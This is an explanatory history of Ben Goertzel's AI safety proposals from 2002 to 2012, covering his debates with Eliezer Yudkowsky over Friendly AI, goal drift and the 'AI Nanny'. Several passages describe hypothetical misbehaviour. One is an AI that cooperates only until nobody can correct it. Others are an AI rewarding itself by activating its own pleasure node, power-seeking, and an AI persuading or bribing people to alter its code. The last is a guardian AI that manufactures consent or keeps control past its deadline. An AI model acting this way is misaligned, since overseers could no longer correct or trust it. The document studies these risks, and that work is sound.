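# Ben Goertzel on AI safety, 2002–2012: from the Friendly AI debates to the "AI Nanny"

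## The dispute over Friendly AI and "Thoughts on AI Morality," 2000–2003

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and learn across many domains at or above the human level. Around 2000 he was chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company, and he then led the design of a new AGI system, Novamente. In the same years he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to make such systems safe. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the argument took place on SL4, an e-mail list about the Singularity, a point at which technology, driven by AI, changes too fast for people to follow. Goertzel kept revising his position for a decade, and in 2011–2012 he proposed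 an "AI Nanny", a limited superhuman AI that would watch over humanity and delay the Singularity.

The two men were on good terms. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Both also thought they might need answers soon, though neither of their forecasts came true. In April 2001, Goertzel (2001) guessed in *RE: How to help create a singularity* that a team could turn Webmind's software into a real AI in one to three years. The following January, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re: When Singularity?* that the Singularity would most probably come between 2008 and 2015.

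Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about self-modification, in which an AI rewrites its own program, usually to become more intelligent. Goertzel distinguished three depths of self-modification in a message that Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: Seed AI milestones*. At the first, a human brain learns new ways of learning while its basic machinery stays fixed. At the second, an altered brain might gain new neurotransmitters, and at the third, a more radically altered brain might rebuild itself molecule by molecule out of different parts. Yudkowsky called ordinary learning weak self-improvement and the two deeper kinds strong, because in those the thing that does the improving also gets better. Strong self-improvement could produce a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise from about human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence. A soft takeoff is gradual.

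### One goal at the top

Yudkowsky (2001) set out his proposal for Friendly AI in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A Friendly AI's highest goal is to be good to humans, and it keeps that goal as it improves itself. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since the AI will outgrow it. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not hold an AI by force. Safety would therefore depend on getting the AI's own goals right.

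In Goertzel's summary of the design, Friendliness is the top goal and every other goal serves it. For instance, the AI keeps itself running only because it reasons that it can do more good that way. Programmers cannot write Friendliness down as a set of rules, so they set up the goal system first and then teach the AI, through interaction, what counts as Friendly. They keep it away from the outside world, including the Internet, until it has learned enough.

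Yudkowsky expected such a goal to survive self-modification because the AI would judge each proposed change by that same goal. Parents who love their children would refuse a drug that ended that love, even if it promised them an easier life, because they judge the offer by what they care about now. Similarly, a Friendly AI would reject a change that made it less Friendly. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be sensitive to what its programmers had meant, rather than bound to a fixed definition, so that it could notice when they had described Friendliness badly.

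*Creating Friendly AI* opens with an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

Yudkowsky had already identified one weakness himself. In a passage quoted by Fabulich (2000) in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI*, he observed that an AI would do most tasks, such as playing chess, the same way whether it was friendly or hostile. It would therefore accumulate learned detail around its subgoals, while its top goal stayed "crystalline and brittle".

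### How a goal could drift

Goertzel made his first detailed objection on 8 March 2002 in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel 2002), an SL4 post containing a draft section of his book on Novamente. Novamente stores knowledge as a web of nodes and links, and its goals are nodes like any other, with no built-in ranking. Goertzel thought it could still imitate Yudkowsky's scheme. The programmers would feed constant activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to form links that represent its other goals as special cases of that one, producing an approximate hierarchy with Friendliness on top.

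He doubted that the hierarchy would last. If the AI makes a small mistake while rewriting itself to stay Friendly, it may become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It then uses that worse judgment to guide its next rewrite, and the mistakes can compound. This is called goal drift, the gradual change in an AI's goals, or in what they mean to it, as the AI changes.

How much of the original notion of Friendliness survives repeated modification depends heavily on the size of the errors. To use invented numbers, if each modification preserves 99% of the notion, about 37% remains after 100 modifications (0.99^100). If each preserves 99.9%, about 90% remains. This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody, including the AI, corrects them. Yudkowsky would deny both assumptions. Goertzel took him to believe that an AI able to rewrite itself skilfully would make too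 few errors of inference for the notion to degrade. Other invented numbers support that view. If the first modification loses 1% and each later one loses half as much as the one before, the total loss stays below 2% however many modifications follow. The disagreement is therefore about how fast accuracy improves compared with how fast changes accumulate, and nobody could measure either in 2002.

Goertzel had a second version of the argument that doesn't depend on mistakes. A concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its relations to a huge number of other concepts, and a deep self-modification changes many of those. For example, a rewrite could leave the stored goal "be good to people" unchanged but narrow the AI's concept of a person, so that the goal protects fewer people. Goertzel considered adding a further goal, never to let the concept of Friendliness change much, but thought it would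 be very hard to secure because the node for a concept can look identical while the relations that give it meaning change.

Goertzel suggested instead that an AI living among Friendly humans might keep a human-like notion of Friendliness. He reasoned that people who talk to each other often tend to keep the same definitions, which is a large part of what a culture is. He conceded that this was no "demonstrable panacea". It is the weakest part of the message. People's concepts stay similar partly because they have similar brains and need one another, and neither would be true of a vastly superhuman AI. Two months later, Goertzel wrote that the moral outlook of a human mind uploaded into a computer would probably change rapidly. If so, shared concepts depend on shared circumstances as well as on conversation.

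Goertzel had compared goal systems to the weather, arguing that both are complex systems whose stability nobody can predict from first principles. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on. Yudkowsky (2002) rejected the comparison on 3 May in *Re: supergoal stability*. He argued that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, makes choices and tries to improve itself, and that anyone who sees only random drift is overlooking the forces that make it more than that.

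This rules out drift as a purely random process. It is less effective against the argument of 8 March, which already assumed an AI that was trying to stay Friendly and went wrong because its standard of Friendliness had drifted. An AI can correct that kind of error only by checking against something outside its current idea of Friendliness. Yudkowsky proposed the programmers' intent, but the AI's concept of that intent belongs to the same web of concepts as its concept of Friendliness. Yudkowsky later dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete, but he kept the claim that a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to preserve its motives, and he set out to find a formal theory of how. Goertzel was still working on the problem more than twenty years later, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024).

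### Which values might last

In "Thoughts on AI Morality", finished in May, Goertzel (2002) uses the objection as a starting point for design. If self-modification puts an AGI's goals at risk, he argues, its designer should ask which values are likely to survive it, and then how to give the AGI values that are both durable and acceptable to people.

Goertzel began by distinguishing basic values from derived ones. Human life is a basic value that nearly all humans share. "Thou shalt not kill" and "abortion is wrong" are derived values, moral rules that particular cultures have drawn from it, and these vary enormously. For example, most Americans accepted capital punishment, while many other nations found it barbaric. Goertzel concluded that since humans disagree this much despite their shared biology, it would be foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at modern Western morality by itself. Another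 kind of mind can also divide basic from derived values differently. An AGI might hold "value life" as basic and treat "value human life" as one rule derived from it, with about the same status that "value cows" has for us.

The second ingredient was the dual network, a model of the mind that Goertzel had developed in his books of the 1990s. It joins a hierarchy of concepts to a web of associations. Concepts are more abstract higher in the hierarchy, and the part of the mind that handles an abstract concept largely controls the parts that handle the concepts beneath it. Goertzel thought that complex systems in general tend towards this form, and that self-modification would eventually push an AGI's values into it.

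On this view, Yudkowsky's hierarchy of values was upside down, because it put "Be good to humans", a rather concrete value about one species, at the top, with more general values serving it. Goertzel thought that this was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" of the values once the AI began to rewrite itself. He added that a goal centred on humans would be unnatural to a mind nothing like a human one. He thought it better to put general values at the top and teach kindness to humans as something that follows from them.

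Goertzel's proposed values fall into two groups, according to how hard he thought they would be to build in. The Easy ones are creating new patterns, maintaining diversity, preserving old patterns that have proved valuable, and keeping oneself healthy. A program can measure these mathematically from its first day. The Hard ones are preserving life, making other intelligent or living systems happy, and valuing human happiness and existence. An infant AGI has no concept of life or happiness, and Goertzel did not believe programmers could supply one ready-made.

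Goertzel saw no need in principle for an AGI to be selfish, since human selfishness came from evolution and engineers did not have to reproduce it. But health was on the list because his team had found that early prototypes needed to treat running out of memory as immediately bad, without first working out that it would be bad for the universe in the long run.

In Novamente, programmers would instill the Easy values through the PleasureNode, a component roughly analogous to the brain's pleasure chemistry. The system's simplest goal is to increase this node's satisfaction, which the programmers wire to rise when the system creates new patterns, knows a diverse set of them or preserves valuable old ones. For the Hard values, Goertzel considered two methods. The first was to wait until the system had formed its own concept of human happiness and then connect that concept to the PleasureNode.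 He thought this unpromising because Novamente spreads a concept over many nodes and links, making it hard to find and easy to damage, and because later self-modifications would probably undo the connection. He preferred training, in which teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was in the presence of living things and happy people, until it came to value them. This would require vision and hearing good enough to read human emotion, and the Novamente team had put that work off for at least a couple of years.

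An objection Yudkowsky made to Bill Hibbard the next year bears on this plan. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to reward AI for signs of happiness in human faces, voices and body language. In an exchange quoted in Hibbard (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky replied that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such an AI just as well, and that the scheme would seem to work until the AI had the power to make them. Unlike a fixed smile detector, Goertzel's teachers could withhold pleasure from a system they saw cheating, but only while they controlled its supply of pleasure. An AI that rewrites its own code can get around them by activating its own PleasureNode.

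A deeper problem with the essay is that none of the Easy values concerns people. Goertzel expected these values to be the most likely to survive repeated self-modification, and gave the Hard values "at least a prayer of survival". An AGI that kept only the Easy values would go on creating varied patterns and preserving itself, with no reason to keep humans around. Goertzel recognized a similar risk when he warned that a system might reach superhuman intelligence while focused on mathematics and weather data, without ever learning to tell whether a human was happy. He hoped that general values at the top would keep the humane ones below them in place. But an AGI can value diversity and new patterns without caring about anyone, so it is hard to see how the general values would preserve the humane ones.

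Goertzel described the dual network as a hypothesis and his remarks as "speculations and intuitions". He said that he and Yudkowsky were both guessing at probabilities that could not be determined from any existing theory, with Yudkowsky guessing that the risk of losing Friendliness was fairly low and Goertzel guessing that it was extremely high.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2002) replied within days, on 6 May, in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, a short message that he said was not a full commentary. He disputed the claim that abstract concepts belong at the top of a goal system. He thought Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events. Categories become more abstract as one moves from spaniel to dog to animal. But when someone saves money to buy a house, the saving is a means and the house is an end, and the house is no more abstract than the saving.

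Goertzel also argued that goals tend to centre on what psychologists call basic-level categories, the most abstract categories that a person can still picture specifically, such as "dog" rather than "animal". For humans, he wrote, Friendliness often consists of things at about this level, and they might become basic-level for an AI too as its mind developed. Even if they stayed highly abstract, he saw no great difficulty in keeping them stable, as long as the AI kept receiving feedback from experience (a programmer pressing a yes/no button would be enough) and known relations linked the abstract concepts to concrete ones.

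This is a strong reply to the dual-network argument. The argument works only if abstraction and control go together in goals, as they do in concepts on Goertzel's model, and he had given no evidence for this beyond the model's appeal. Without that assumption, the concreteness of "be good to humans" is no reason to expect an upheaval.

Yudkowsky's reply does much less to address drift. Anchoring an abstract concept to concrete ones helps only while the concrete ones keep their meaning, and Goertzel had argued in March that a deep rewrite of the AI could change all of them together. The yes/no button works only if the programmers can still understand what they are approving and the AI still cares about their answer. It also brought Yudkowsky close to Goertzel's remedy, since both now relied on humans continuing to correct the AI. Yudkowsky said that a mind unlike ours might find Friendliness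 a natural category, but he did not show that it would, and his view is the same kind of guess as Goertzel's that it would not.

### Teaching before the takeoff

In June 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about whether people would have enough time to teach an AI its values. In *RE: Seed AI*, Goertzel (2002) expected an AI to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own code. He argued that programming demands long chains of complex inference, which is why most people cannot do it, while ordinary language needs broad experience but mostly simple thinking. By solving problems alongside people, the AI would pick up their ways of thinking, much as a mathematics student learns to prove theorems from other people's proofs. Yudkowsky expected the reverse, because an AI lives "right next to source code" and can experiment on it quickly without needing the outside world,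 whereas human language is foreign to it. If he was right, an AI could become very good at reprogramming itself before it understood much of what its teachers said, and Goertzel's training for the Hard values would come too late.

The proposed precautions therefore differed too. *Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message on SL4, had already taken the strict view that before a hard takeoff starts, the programmers should finish Friendly AI or, failing that, must at least give the AI the goal of a "controlled ascent", meaning that it limits the speed of its own improvement. Goertzel wanted to learn from young AGIs first. He accepted that a systematic theory of AI morality might one day prove necessary, and expected to find out through experiments.

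Yudkowsky thought experiments could not do this. He imagined a programmer who believes that self-interest leads to cooperation and so builds a purely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because doing so serves its interests, and the programmer sees the theory confirmed at every stage. It stops cooperating when it no longer needs to, and by then nobody can correct it. Goertzel agreed that this could happen but said he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings to indicate how likely it was. Yudkowsky admitted that his confidence rested on theory he had not published. Even without that theory, his example shows that good behaviour in a young AGI is poor evidence of how a mature one will behave, and Goertzel's programme relied on such evidence.

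A disagreement about how fast AI would advance underlay this dispute, and it began when Goertzel and Yudkowsky met on the list. In October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel pictured an AI growing slowly more intelligent within a human economy, and that he hoped to persuade Goertzel at least to "overdesign" for a faster rise. In May 2001, in *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky called the idea that AI would reach the human level and then stay there for fifty years anthropomorphic.

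By 2003 Goertzel had moved some way toward the Singularity Institute's position. Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, which attacked the Institute's approach, had started a long argument after he posted it to SL4 and a second mailing list on AGI. In a message of 23 May, quoted in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), Goertzel wrote that the key point in the argument was the division between people who expect a hard takeoff and people who expect a soft one. He argued that only a soft takeoff leaves room for government regulation and careful peer review, and that most of what the Institute said was about a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he said "doesn't really bring much reassurance".

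Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, and his case for regulation depended on that interval. Once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, voters would demand action, and designers would have to satisfy inspectors that their systems were safe. Projects that refused would struggle to hide their computers and staff. He thought unsafe AI was almost certain without regulation. But he granted that regulation would come too late if the Singularity came too fast for the public and the government to react, and a semi-hard takeoff might well be that fast.

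## "Encouraging a Positive Transcension," 2004: a self-improving AI or a guardian AI

Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI. Less than a year later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) considered giving much of that job to an AI. He described two options. In the first, which he nicknamed "AI Buddha", people would build an AI on a good ethical principle and let it rewrite itself until it was vastly more intelligent than they were. In the second, "AI Big Brother", they would build a stable AI that stopped anyone from creating dangerous technology. Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha, but wanted much more research before anyone chose.

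Goertzel used the word "Transcension" for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind. A Singularity is a sudden Transcension, but one could also come slowly, even if technology advanced at a steady rate. He thought that what people did now might decide what came afterwards. It might also make no difference, either because every route leads to the same end state or because humans would merely be joining older minds that had already transcended. He had no idea how likely each possibility was.

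### Happiness, growth and choice

Goertzel needed a principle for judging outcomes that was general enough for minds nothing like ours. He started with happiness, but maximizing happiness alone might produce a universe that is one endless wave of pleasure, with no thought or life in it. So he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Constant bliss fails this test because it produces nothing new.

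Goertzel argued that an AI that valued only happiness and growth would have a reason to replace humans painlessly. People are not especially happy, and the matter and energy that sustain them could probably support happier and more creative minds. In his words, "we are basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added a third value, choice, meaning that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. The resulting Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth was to maximize happiness, growth and choice.

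An AI may override choice, however, because it cannot maximize happiness, growth and choice all at once and has to weigh them against each other. Goertzel gave no weights. When the wills of two beings conflict, his rule is to side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. Suppose people want to keep the Earth, while a superhuman AI wants to turn it into a computer running trillions of happier minds. The people's wishes count for something, but the rule favours the AI. Goertzel considered putting choice first and using happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. He decided against it because, if all minds chose to live alone in video games, they could then stay unhappy and never grow.

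Goertzel acknowledged that human survival was therefore not guaranteed. He wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice mattered much more than whether the human race lasted for millions of years. He imagined humanity choosing to end itself gracefully once it became obsolete, though he called this "intentionally outrageous" and said he would never act against his own species.

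Goertzel's list of values for an AGI had changed since 2002, when it included preserving valuable old patterns and valuing human existence. Philip Sutton, who read a draft of the 2004 essay, pointed out that it left out preserving what already exists. Goertzel replied that he saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past, though people should be free to keep what they cared about. He left out compassion because he thought it would follow from the other three values, since being good to others is usually an effective way to get their help.

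### Universal attractors

Goertzel's main argument for this principle was that it might last. He borrowed the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of changing systems. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. Goertzel used the word more loosely, for any pattern that tends to arise from many different starting conditions, and called it a universal attractor if it arises in many different kinds of system. He thought growth was a good example, because new patterns generate further patterns. He argued that choice was another, because evolution had produced strong-willed creatures from weaker-willed ones, and that joy was too, if one believes that people can feel more of it than trilobites could.

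Goertzel concluded that an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself is more likely to keep a principle of this kind than a concrete rule such as "Don't kill humans", and that such a principle is also ethically better, all else equal.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Traits spread through evolution when the creatures that have them leave more offspring. A single AI rewriting its own code has no such competition, and what it keeps depends on how it chooses its changes. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. That condition doesn't involve how abstract a goal is or how often it occurs in nature. The parents in Yudkowsky's example would refuse the drug even though love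 for particular children is a very concrete value.

These arguments concern an agent's deliberate changes, but Goertzel also worried about accidental drift. A short, abstract principle might survive accidents better than a long list of rules, though its meaning can shift more easily. He expected joy, growth and choice to be grounded in human feelings at first and to gain "other, related groundings" later. An AI could then keep all three words while changing what they referred to. In 2002, he had argued that Friendliness would be lost in this way.

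Goertzel's examples of joy and will also come from evolved animals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose minds seem to us very different. But their brains were nearly identical, and both minds sit in a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so traits that are common in that part may be rare in the rest of the space.

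Three years earlier, Goertzel had used attractors to reach a much gloomier view. Writing to Yudkowsky by e-mail in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) guessed that AIs would drift towards indifference to humans. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution, the system had ended up wherever the basin of attraction was large, and the starting point had made little difference. If indifference had a larger basin than friendliness, AIs would end up indifferent however friendly the first ones were. He expected most AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people. The 2004 essay is more hopeful because Goertzel thought that moderate compassion was a universal attractor, since it had evolved in small tribes whose members needed each other to survive. But a vastly superhuman AI would not need us, so it would not have that reason to be kind to us.

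The second conclusion, that a universal attractor is ethically better, is weaker still. Parasitism has evolved many times, but that does not make it good. Goertzel conceded that nobody can prove a basic ethical premise by reason, and that universal attractors might contradict one another. He also gave the counterexample of a lust for power, which he thought would probably survive repeated self-modification because it is simple and abstract. Goertzel's much later *Goals That Grow Back* still lists among the questions to settle whether persistence is "the same as goodness, or just stubbornness".

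Some people feared that any sufficiently intelligent AI would seize all the computing power it could. Goertzel thought this "Megalomaniac AI" would be hard to stop once it got going, but that few starting points led to it. He thought a programmer would probably have to put the lust for power in deliberately, and he blamed the fear on anthropomorphism. But an AI can also want power as a means to something else. In his own 2001 e-mails, he described AIs competing for computing resources without enmity, because each has its own idea of how best to create knowledge. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with new patterns would have the same reason to take what it could.

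### The case against "Humane AI"

Goertzel contrasted his principle with Yudkowsky's view that "The important thing is not to be human but to be humane." On that view, human nature contains good traits, such as empathy, and bad ones, such as tribalism, and the humane traits are the ones we wish we had. Yudkowsky read an earlier draft and complained that it did not do justice to his theory, Friendly AI. Goertzel was still unsure he understood it, so he criticized a theory he had put together himself, "Humane AI", which he believed was similar. He acknowledged that Friendly AI might have answers he had missed.

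A Humane AI would accept an ethical system to the extent that people, after careful thought and discussion, would on average judge it good. Goertzel doubted that this standard is well defined, since different ways of combining people's wishes may give different results. Asking what people would want if they were wiser requires a separate ethical standard for what counts as wiser.

He also disliked what the majority would probably contribute, such as belief in God, which most people consider a good part of human nature. Goertzel thought it ethically undesirable and felt a responsibility to keep it out of any AGI. He admitted that judging most of humanity wrong might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal", but pointed out that majorities had once approved of slavery. He also thought that humaneness, as a messy network of habits and feelings, was unlikely to survive repeated self-modification, even if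 everyone agreed on what it was.

Yudkowsky's own account, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, appeared later in 2004 and answers part of this. He imagined someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters, that person wants box B. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, so it would disregard a mistaken belief however many people held it. His proposal still leaves open what counts as thinking more clearly. Goertzel's principle has a similar gap, because somebody must define happiness and choose the weights. He acknowledged that it fitted modern American culture better than many others and that he was projecting his own culture onto the future, which makes it harder to believe that he had found something universal.

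Goertzel wanted to build the principle into the working parts of an AI as well as teach it. Novamente would reward its concept-forming processes for producing concepts that contained new patterns and were pleasant to think about. He thought choice was already present, since Novamente consisted of many semi-autonomous agents that made their own decisions. He also imagined an "AI Buddha", with parts that studied and simulated other minds. But giving a program's components freedom doesn't protect anyone outside the program, and simulating people would be just as useful to an AI that was trying to manipulate them.

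### Six responses to dangerous technology

Besides AI, Goertzel saw danger in advanced genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. He expected these technologies to make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth. He considered six responses.

One option was to give up advanced technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000. Goertzel thought this highly unlikely, because each small advance brings benefits that most people will not refuse, and the few who do will not change the course of technology. He thought it far more likely that violent opponents of technology would force everyone to give it up by destroying civilization. He was also very sceptical that changing human culture would make fewer people want to harm others, since he believed traits like violence and dishonesty were rooted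 in biology. Changing the brain or the genome directly might work, but many people would reject it.

Another possibility was to let people have the technologies, with safeguards. Goertzel found this somewhat plausible, but a single technology that was hard to safeguard could end humanity. He concluded that safeguards could work only with a worldwide police state, and that rebels and hackers might defeat even that.

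The last two responses used AI: AGIs less destructive than humans could take charge of developing the other technologies, or AGIs that did not try to improve themselves could keep dangerous technology out of human hands. Goertzel thought these two, along with changing human biology, were the most likely to succeed. He saw it as an advantage of AGI that a small group could build it and affect the whole world even if most people disliked the idea. This also makes a guardian AI's job difficult, because it has to find every small group that might build a rival.

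### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel called such a guardian the Singularity Steward, and he revived the idea in 2011 as the AI Nanny. The Steward's goal would be to keep the human condition roughly as it is, with improvements such as less disease and longer lives. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, and would aim to increase its intelligence only in an emergency such as an alien invasion. He also thought it natural for the Steward to depend on humans for its survival.

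The Steward would search huge amounts of surveillance data for people who might be developing dangerous technology. Goertzel suggested it might eventually scan brains worldwide in real time, looking for thoughts of murder or of building self-modifying AI or anything else that could rival it. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. He said the whole idea grated against his values, but it might be the best option if nobody could work out soon enough what a self-improving AI would do.

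Goertzel also described a more attractive version, which he called Cautious Developmentalism. The Steward and selected scientists would study the dangerous technologies very slowly. The Steward would be hard-wired to allow a move towards Transcension only if it and the vast majority of human beings agreed. In the meantime, people could live without poverty in small city-states of their choice and freely develop mathematics, music and art. Goertzel compared this with Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. His Steward, by contrast, would respect human will except when people's choices seemed likely to endanger humanity's survival.

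Goertzel called building a Steward "a much easier problem" than building an AI that stays good while it rewrites itself. A Steward would avoid most of the drift he had described in 2002, but its makers would still have to give it the right goals the first time, including a sound idea of which research threatens humanity and how much freedom people should have. Making it depend on people and requiring majority consent are both weak checks, because a machine that can read and alter minds could produce the consent itself. Hard-wiring might also fail. Twenty years later, Goertzel doubted that fixed code would restrain an AI at or above the human level, because the AI might persuade or bribe others to change the code.

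The difficulty Goertzel stressed was political. A government or another powerful group would most likely build the Steward, and would want it to serve that group's interests. To avoid this, he thought, either the world's politics and culture would have to become more rational and ethical, or a small group with good intentions would have to build the Steward first. That group might be an international team of scientists, or people working within the United Nations or a national government.

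To help with the first of these, he proposed a "Global Brain Mindplex", an AGI that would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into new ideas and send those ideas back to people, whose responses would feed the next round. Goertzel had been excited about the idea in the late 1990s but lost interest because a Transcension seemed more exciting. He now thought the Mindplex could serve as the Steward and help create the rational institutions that people had failed to create alone.

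But Goertzel wrote that building the Mindplex would take a group with a lot of money and "genuinely broad-minded positive ethical intentions". The Mindplex is supposed to make up for a lack of trustworthy builders, so needing such builders defeats its purpose. It also conflicts with his case against Humane AI. Drawing on everyone's thoughts would bring in the majority beliefs he wanted to keep out of AGI, and filtering those thoughts would require the builders to decide which beliefs to remove.

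### The decision plan

Goertzel ended with a plan for choosing between the Steward and a self-improving AI. Researchers would first study AI below the human level as intensely and quickly as they could. Speed mattered because people might otherwise master nanotechnology and genetic engineering first. The researchers would then present their findings to the public and try to make as many people as possible comfortable with the ideas, so that more could take part in the decision. If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, developers would build a Steward and continue research slowly. If the dangers looked acceptable compared with the others facing humanity, they would build AGIs as fast as possible and teach them the chosen ethical principles.

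Goertzel did not say how dangerous self-modifying AI would have to be before people should stop. His one example was finding that such AIs tended to become evil and power-hungry, but he did not say how probable this had to be or what test would show it. He also did not settle who should decide. He opposed leaving the choice to one person or a tiny research team, was unsure about Hibbard's preference for American-style democracy, and left the subject for another essay.

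Goertzel was more definite about consent. He doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do now after a Transcension. Its supporters could therefore only lie about the risk, go ahead against most people's will, or persuade people that the risk was worth taking, which was the option Goertzel chose.

The plan depends on learning from weak AIs how strong ones will behave. Goertzel hoped such experiments would show whether abstract principles survive self-modification better than concrete ones, but he admitted that their value was limited, because a Transcension would make earlier expectations obsolete. Yudkowsky's example of a selfish AI that cooperates only until it no longer needs to is a more specific reason for doubt. Experiments could therefore show that self-modifying AI was dangerous much more easily than they could show it was safe. Under the plan, even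 a clear warning would lead to building the Steward, which is itself an AI more intelligent than humans.

Goertzel (2008) returned to the theory four years later, on 30 August 2008, in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, where he announced a short mathematical paper on goal drift. He represented goals that refer to themselves, such as a goal that includes its own preservation, with hypersets, sets that can contain themselves. He treated self-modification as the repeated application of a mathematical operation, so that he could ask whether the goals eventually settle down. He suggested that some goals people care about might plausibly survive, but left open how serious drift would be in practice. "I certainly didn't answer the question," he wrote, and he warned readers not to mistake the equations for proof.

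In June 2020, Goertzel (2020) tried a similar approach on an AI that starts with the goal of promoting growth, joy and choice and keeps improving that goal in what it takes to be the original spirit. He compared this to drawing a Koch snowflake, a fractal whose outline gains finer detail at each step. The first few versions look quite different, but by the hundredth the changes are tiny. He tentatively concluded that an AI far along in such a series might keep its goals roughly constant. He knew of no reason to think self-modification wouldn't make the goals drift radically in an AI at the start, when they are close to human ones.

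## The "AI Nanny" proposal of 2011–2012 and the objections to it

Goertzel disliked the Singularity Steward when he described it in 2004 and treated it as a fallback. By August 2011 he had moved, "gradually and reluctantly", towards thinking that such a machine might be humanity's best option. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a popular essay for *H+ Magazine*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people. It would protect them from their own technology for up to two centuries while they worked out how to bring about a good Singularity.

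Goertzel published an academic version of the proposal in January 2012, in a set of commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on an article by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that human-level AI would lead, probably within centuries, to AI far beyond the human level unless a "defeater" prevented it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers distinguishes situational defeaters, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of resources, from motivational ones, such as a decision not to build more intelligent successors. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) presented the Nanny as a plausible way a motivational defeater could arise.

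Unusually, people would have to decide against superintelligence only once, because the Nanny would then stop anyone who still wanted to build it. The issue's guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction*, placed Goertzel among those who want to constrain AI both internally, through its values, and externally. The Nanny would be constrained internally by its own goals, and it would constrain everyone else's AI externally by policing it.

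In the article, Goertzel allowed for a Nanny that delays a Singularity or one that prevents it "eternally". In the 2011 essay, which contains the detailed design, he wanted only a delay.

### The alternatives he rejected

Goertzel arrived at the AI Nanny proposal by ruling out other options. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only the most dangerous lines of research. Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this while technology kept putting more destructive power in the hands of people with less money and education. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first in the present and then a couple of decades later.

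Goertzel still thought, as he had in 2004, that giving up advanced technology was impractical. He expected China and Russia to treat it as an opportunity if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. His friend Hugo de Garis thought AI would probably make humanity obsolete and urged people to see this as desirable. Yudkowsky's solution, a Friendly AI, could satisfy nearly everyone, but Goertzel wrote that "nobody has any idea how to do such a thing". Human-level AI seemed to need only moderate breakthroughs and ordinary engineering, so he expected the danger to arrive well before Friendly AI did.

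### The design

Goertzel pictured an AGI connected to surveillance systems that covered both the Internet and the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to factories, self-driving cars and people's homes. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. The goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing its goals
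- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its general intelligence
- an instruction to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- an instruction to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers
- an instruction to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
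- an instruction to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel meant this as a sketch of a general class of systems, and he admitted that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He also compared the Nanny to government, an institution he found offensive but thought better than rule by armed gangs.

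Some of these goals can conflict. If a strong majority were content with the Nanny's rule after 200 years and opposed the handover, the Nanny would have to either keep control past its deadline or act against their wishes. Goertzel did not rank the two goals.

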